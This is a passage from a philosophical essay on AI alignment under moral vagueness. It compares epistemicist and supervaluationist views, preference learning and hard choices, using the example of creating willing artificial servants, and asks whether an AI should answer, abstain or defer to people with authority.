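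The classification suggests that a choice of method can rest on an unstated assumption about whether there is a right answer. Dobbe and colleagues also distinguish normative uncertainty, where a system has yet to learn something about its environment, from normative indeterminacy, where people have no prior standard or consensus. But people can lack a consensus even when there is a right answer they don't know. An epistemicist would agree that people have no settled standard for willing servants, but would say that some people's judgments about them are still wrong.

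The pairings are also loose. Both versions of the paper quote Mark Zuckerberg's guess that a mathematical law governs whom and what people care about. The later version uses it as an example of epistemicism, but the earlier one (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2020), which has the same main title, uses it as an example of semantic indeterminacy.

Preference learning is the most important of the three methods, because AI researchers rely on it so much. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Most of them did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in. Dobbe and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of preference learning, in which a machine aims only to satisfy human preferences. It starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source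 of information about them.

This sounds like epistemicism, with a machine trying to discover a hidden truth. The 2020 paper says that epistemicists insist on a "Platonic value function" that ranks all values and that an AI could learn, but epistemicism does not imply that everything has a place in a ranking. On this view, "Clare is a better artist than Dana" is either true or false, but that sentence, "Dana is better than Clare" and "They are equally good" could all be false.

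The usual kind of preference learning represents what people want by a single score for each option, so it assumes that any two options are either equal or one is better than the other. Decision theorists call this assumption completeness. Wang (2026) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that AI agents built to maximise such a score cannot recognise a hard choice, in which neither option is better but the two are not equal. As with the two charity shops, slightly improving one option in a hard choice does not make it better than the other.

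The servants can serve as an example. In this table, the scores are invented, and the last column averages the two readings of "acceptable".

| | Willingness is enough | Its origin matters too | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create no servants | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Create servants | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| Create slightly happier servants | +11 | −9 | +1 |

A system that averages the two scores is indifferent about creating the servants, but favours creating them if they are made slightly happier. This is absurd if the doubt was about where their willingness came from. A system that kept the scores separate would report that the happier servants are better than the others on both readings, but that whether to create any is still unsettled.

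Such a system could learn both scores from human behaviour. It could take a supervaluationist approach by keeping every scoring rule that fits what people have done, treating these rules as precisifications, and acting only where they agree. Averaging the rules looks epistemicist, because it treats them as rival guesses about one hidden truth.

Wang similarly objects to systems that list every option that no other option beats on all objectives. The choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake is easy, but such a list can include both because only the second provides cake. This objection does not apply to a system that compares complete readings of our values, because no admissible reading ranks the cake higher. It is harder to say which readings are admissible, and for cases that nobody has considered, the system may not be able to infer this from past behaviour.

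An epistemicist also has reasons to distrust preference learning. If there is a hidden fact about whether we may create willing servants, the preferences of people who would like to own one are poor evidence of it. The servants' preferences are no better, since the servants want to serve. So a machine that satisfies preferences may well approve of creating them, even if we extend Russell's rule to include the servants' preferences. Bales objects that somebody manufactured some of those preferences, and we cannot answer him with more data about what people and servants want.

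The other pairings are just as loose. An epistemicist may refuse to build a system for fear of being on the wrong side of a boundary she cannot see. Someone who thinks values are incomparable may still want to know what people prefer and whether a system treats groups fairly. Dobbe and colleagues would welcome some of this mixing, since they regard each method as partial and want developers to combine them. They also want developers to give people regular ways to dissent.

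### Whether "human values" refers to anything definite

Suppose an AI is meant to act according to human values. It can be wrong about whether creating willing servants fits those values only if "human values" refers to something that determines the answer.

One argument that there is a right answer in unforeseen cases starts from how easily people learn words. A child learns "tree" from a few examples, far too few to rule out every strange way of grouping objects. So she must already be responding to a real pattern in the world, one that people who grew up elsewhere would probably find too. Perhaps there is also a real pattern in what people want and in how they revise what they want. An AI could then aim at this pattern and understand it better over time, even if never perfectly.

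This may be right, but a definite pattern need not settle every case. The heights of a group of people can have an average of exactly 170 centimetres and a standard deviation of 10, but we cannot tell from these numbers who is tall. Trees are a real pattern, but it is unclear whether a sprouted acorn in a plastic bag is a tree. So an AI could discover exactly what "human values" refers to and still find that the question about the servants is open.

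A defender can answer that the phrase refers to whatever our values would converge on as we learned more, but they may not converge. Armstrong thinks people can extend their values to a case like the teddies in ways that are not stupid, though the result may depend on which analogy they think of first. Someone who starts from pets may approve, and someone who starts from slaves probably will not. Each may feel that she has found out what she valued all along, as Jackman's islander did about aeroplanes.

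In *Is AI Alignment Possible?*, Vinding argues that even one person's present preferences do not determine what she would want in most future situations. One reason is that a brain holds far too little information to rank all possible states of the world. He compares the task to asking what our ancestors ten million years ago preferred about colonising space. The other is that small changes can reverse people's views. Vinding himself moved from classical to negative utilitarianism, which gives priority to reducing suffering, after encountering a modest number of new arguments. He thinks calling such changes an "idealisation" of our preferences is like calling our evolution an idealisation of our ancestors' DNA.

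The argument from information is incomplete, because a short rule can settle more cases than anyone could store, as the definition of "even number" does. If someone's values could be reduced to a rule such as "never create a being to be a tool", those values would already settle the case of the servants, even if she had never thought about it. But few people's values seem to be like that, and most of our rules, such as "respect other people", are no more definite than words like "respect".

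The argument from small changes is better. If two equally reasonable conversations would lead the same person to opposite views of the servants, it is hard to believe that her present preferences already contain the answer. An epistemicist can still say that one conversation would lead her to the wrong view, but would then have to explain why, if both contain only good arguments and true information.

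Vinding notes that none of this conflicts with moral realism, because people can discover moral truths that their preferences don't already imply. So there may be a right answer about whether creating the servants is permissible, even if there is none about what human values recommend. An AI that extended our values as faithfully as anyone could might then be wrong about the servants. Its developers would have to say whether they wanted it to be right about morality or faithful to our values, and they may not have noticed that these are different aims.

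### Answering, abstaining and asking

An epistemicist has a reason to let the AI answer, since a verdict may be true and a good enough system might come to know it. She would want the AI to say how confident it is and to allow for being wrong. On her theory, abstaining in the 100 cases avoids about 20 mistakes but also gives up about 20 true verdicts. Asking people is useful only if they are better placed to know than the AI. If "acceptable" has a reference magnet, a large majority in favour of servants could be wrong, and the AI might be right to disagree with it.

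According to supervaluationism, an AI that abstains in an indeterminate case misses no truth. Rather than just saying "I don't know", it can say that creating the servants is acceptable if willingness is enough, unacceptable if it also matters where the willingness came from, and that our use of the word has not decided between these. People can't tell the AI which reading was correct, but they can say which one they want to adopt from now on. If the indeterminacy is in morality itself rather than in our language, they can only decide what to do.

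Someone still has to decide, because a company that waits for an answer has in effect decided not to create servants for now. The rules Williams proposes for indeterminate cases would let a person choose either way, as long as she kept to her choice. Giving an AI the same freedom seems reckless. Wang contrasts choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, where tossing a coin is fine, with the choice of Jean-Paul Sartre's student between joining the Free French and looking after his mother. The student could not decently toss a coin, and had to work out what to care about most. Wang argues that an AI could do this only by changing its own objectives, which would give it a kind of autonomy we may not want it to have.

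If the case calls for a decision, the AI should ask someone with the authority to make it. It can still help by listing the readings, working out what each would imply for labradors and for cheerful human slaves, and pointing out where someone's answers are inconsistent. It should be wary of asking only its owners. They are easy to reach and will often have a clear preference, but as the servants' future owners they have a stake in the answer, much as employers would in a vote on whether to pay wages.

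All these theories give some reason to wait before creating the servants. If epistemicism is true, the company risks doing something wrong, and on the other theories it would be acting on a question that nobody with the authority to do so has settled. While the company waits, people go without some help with their housework, and perhaps without something more important if the servants could nurse the sick. Waiting does not harm the servants, since a being that nobody has made cannot miss being happy. Once they exist, however, switching them off or changing what they want may also be wrong, so the company could not simply undo a mistake.
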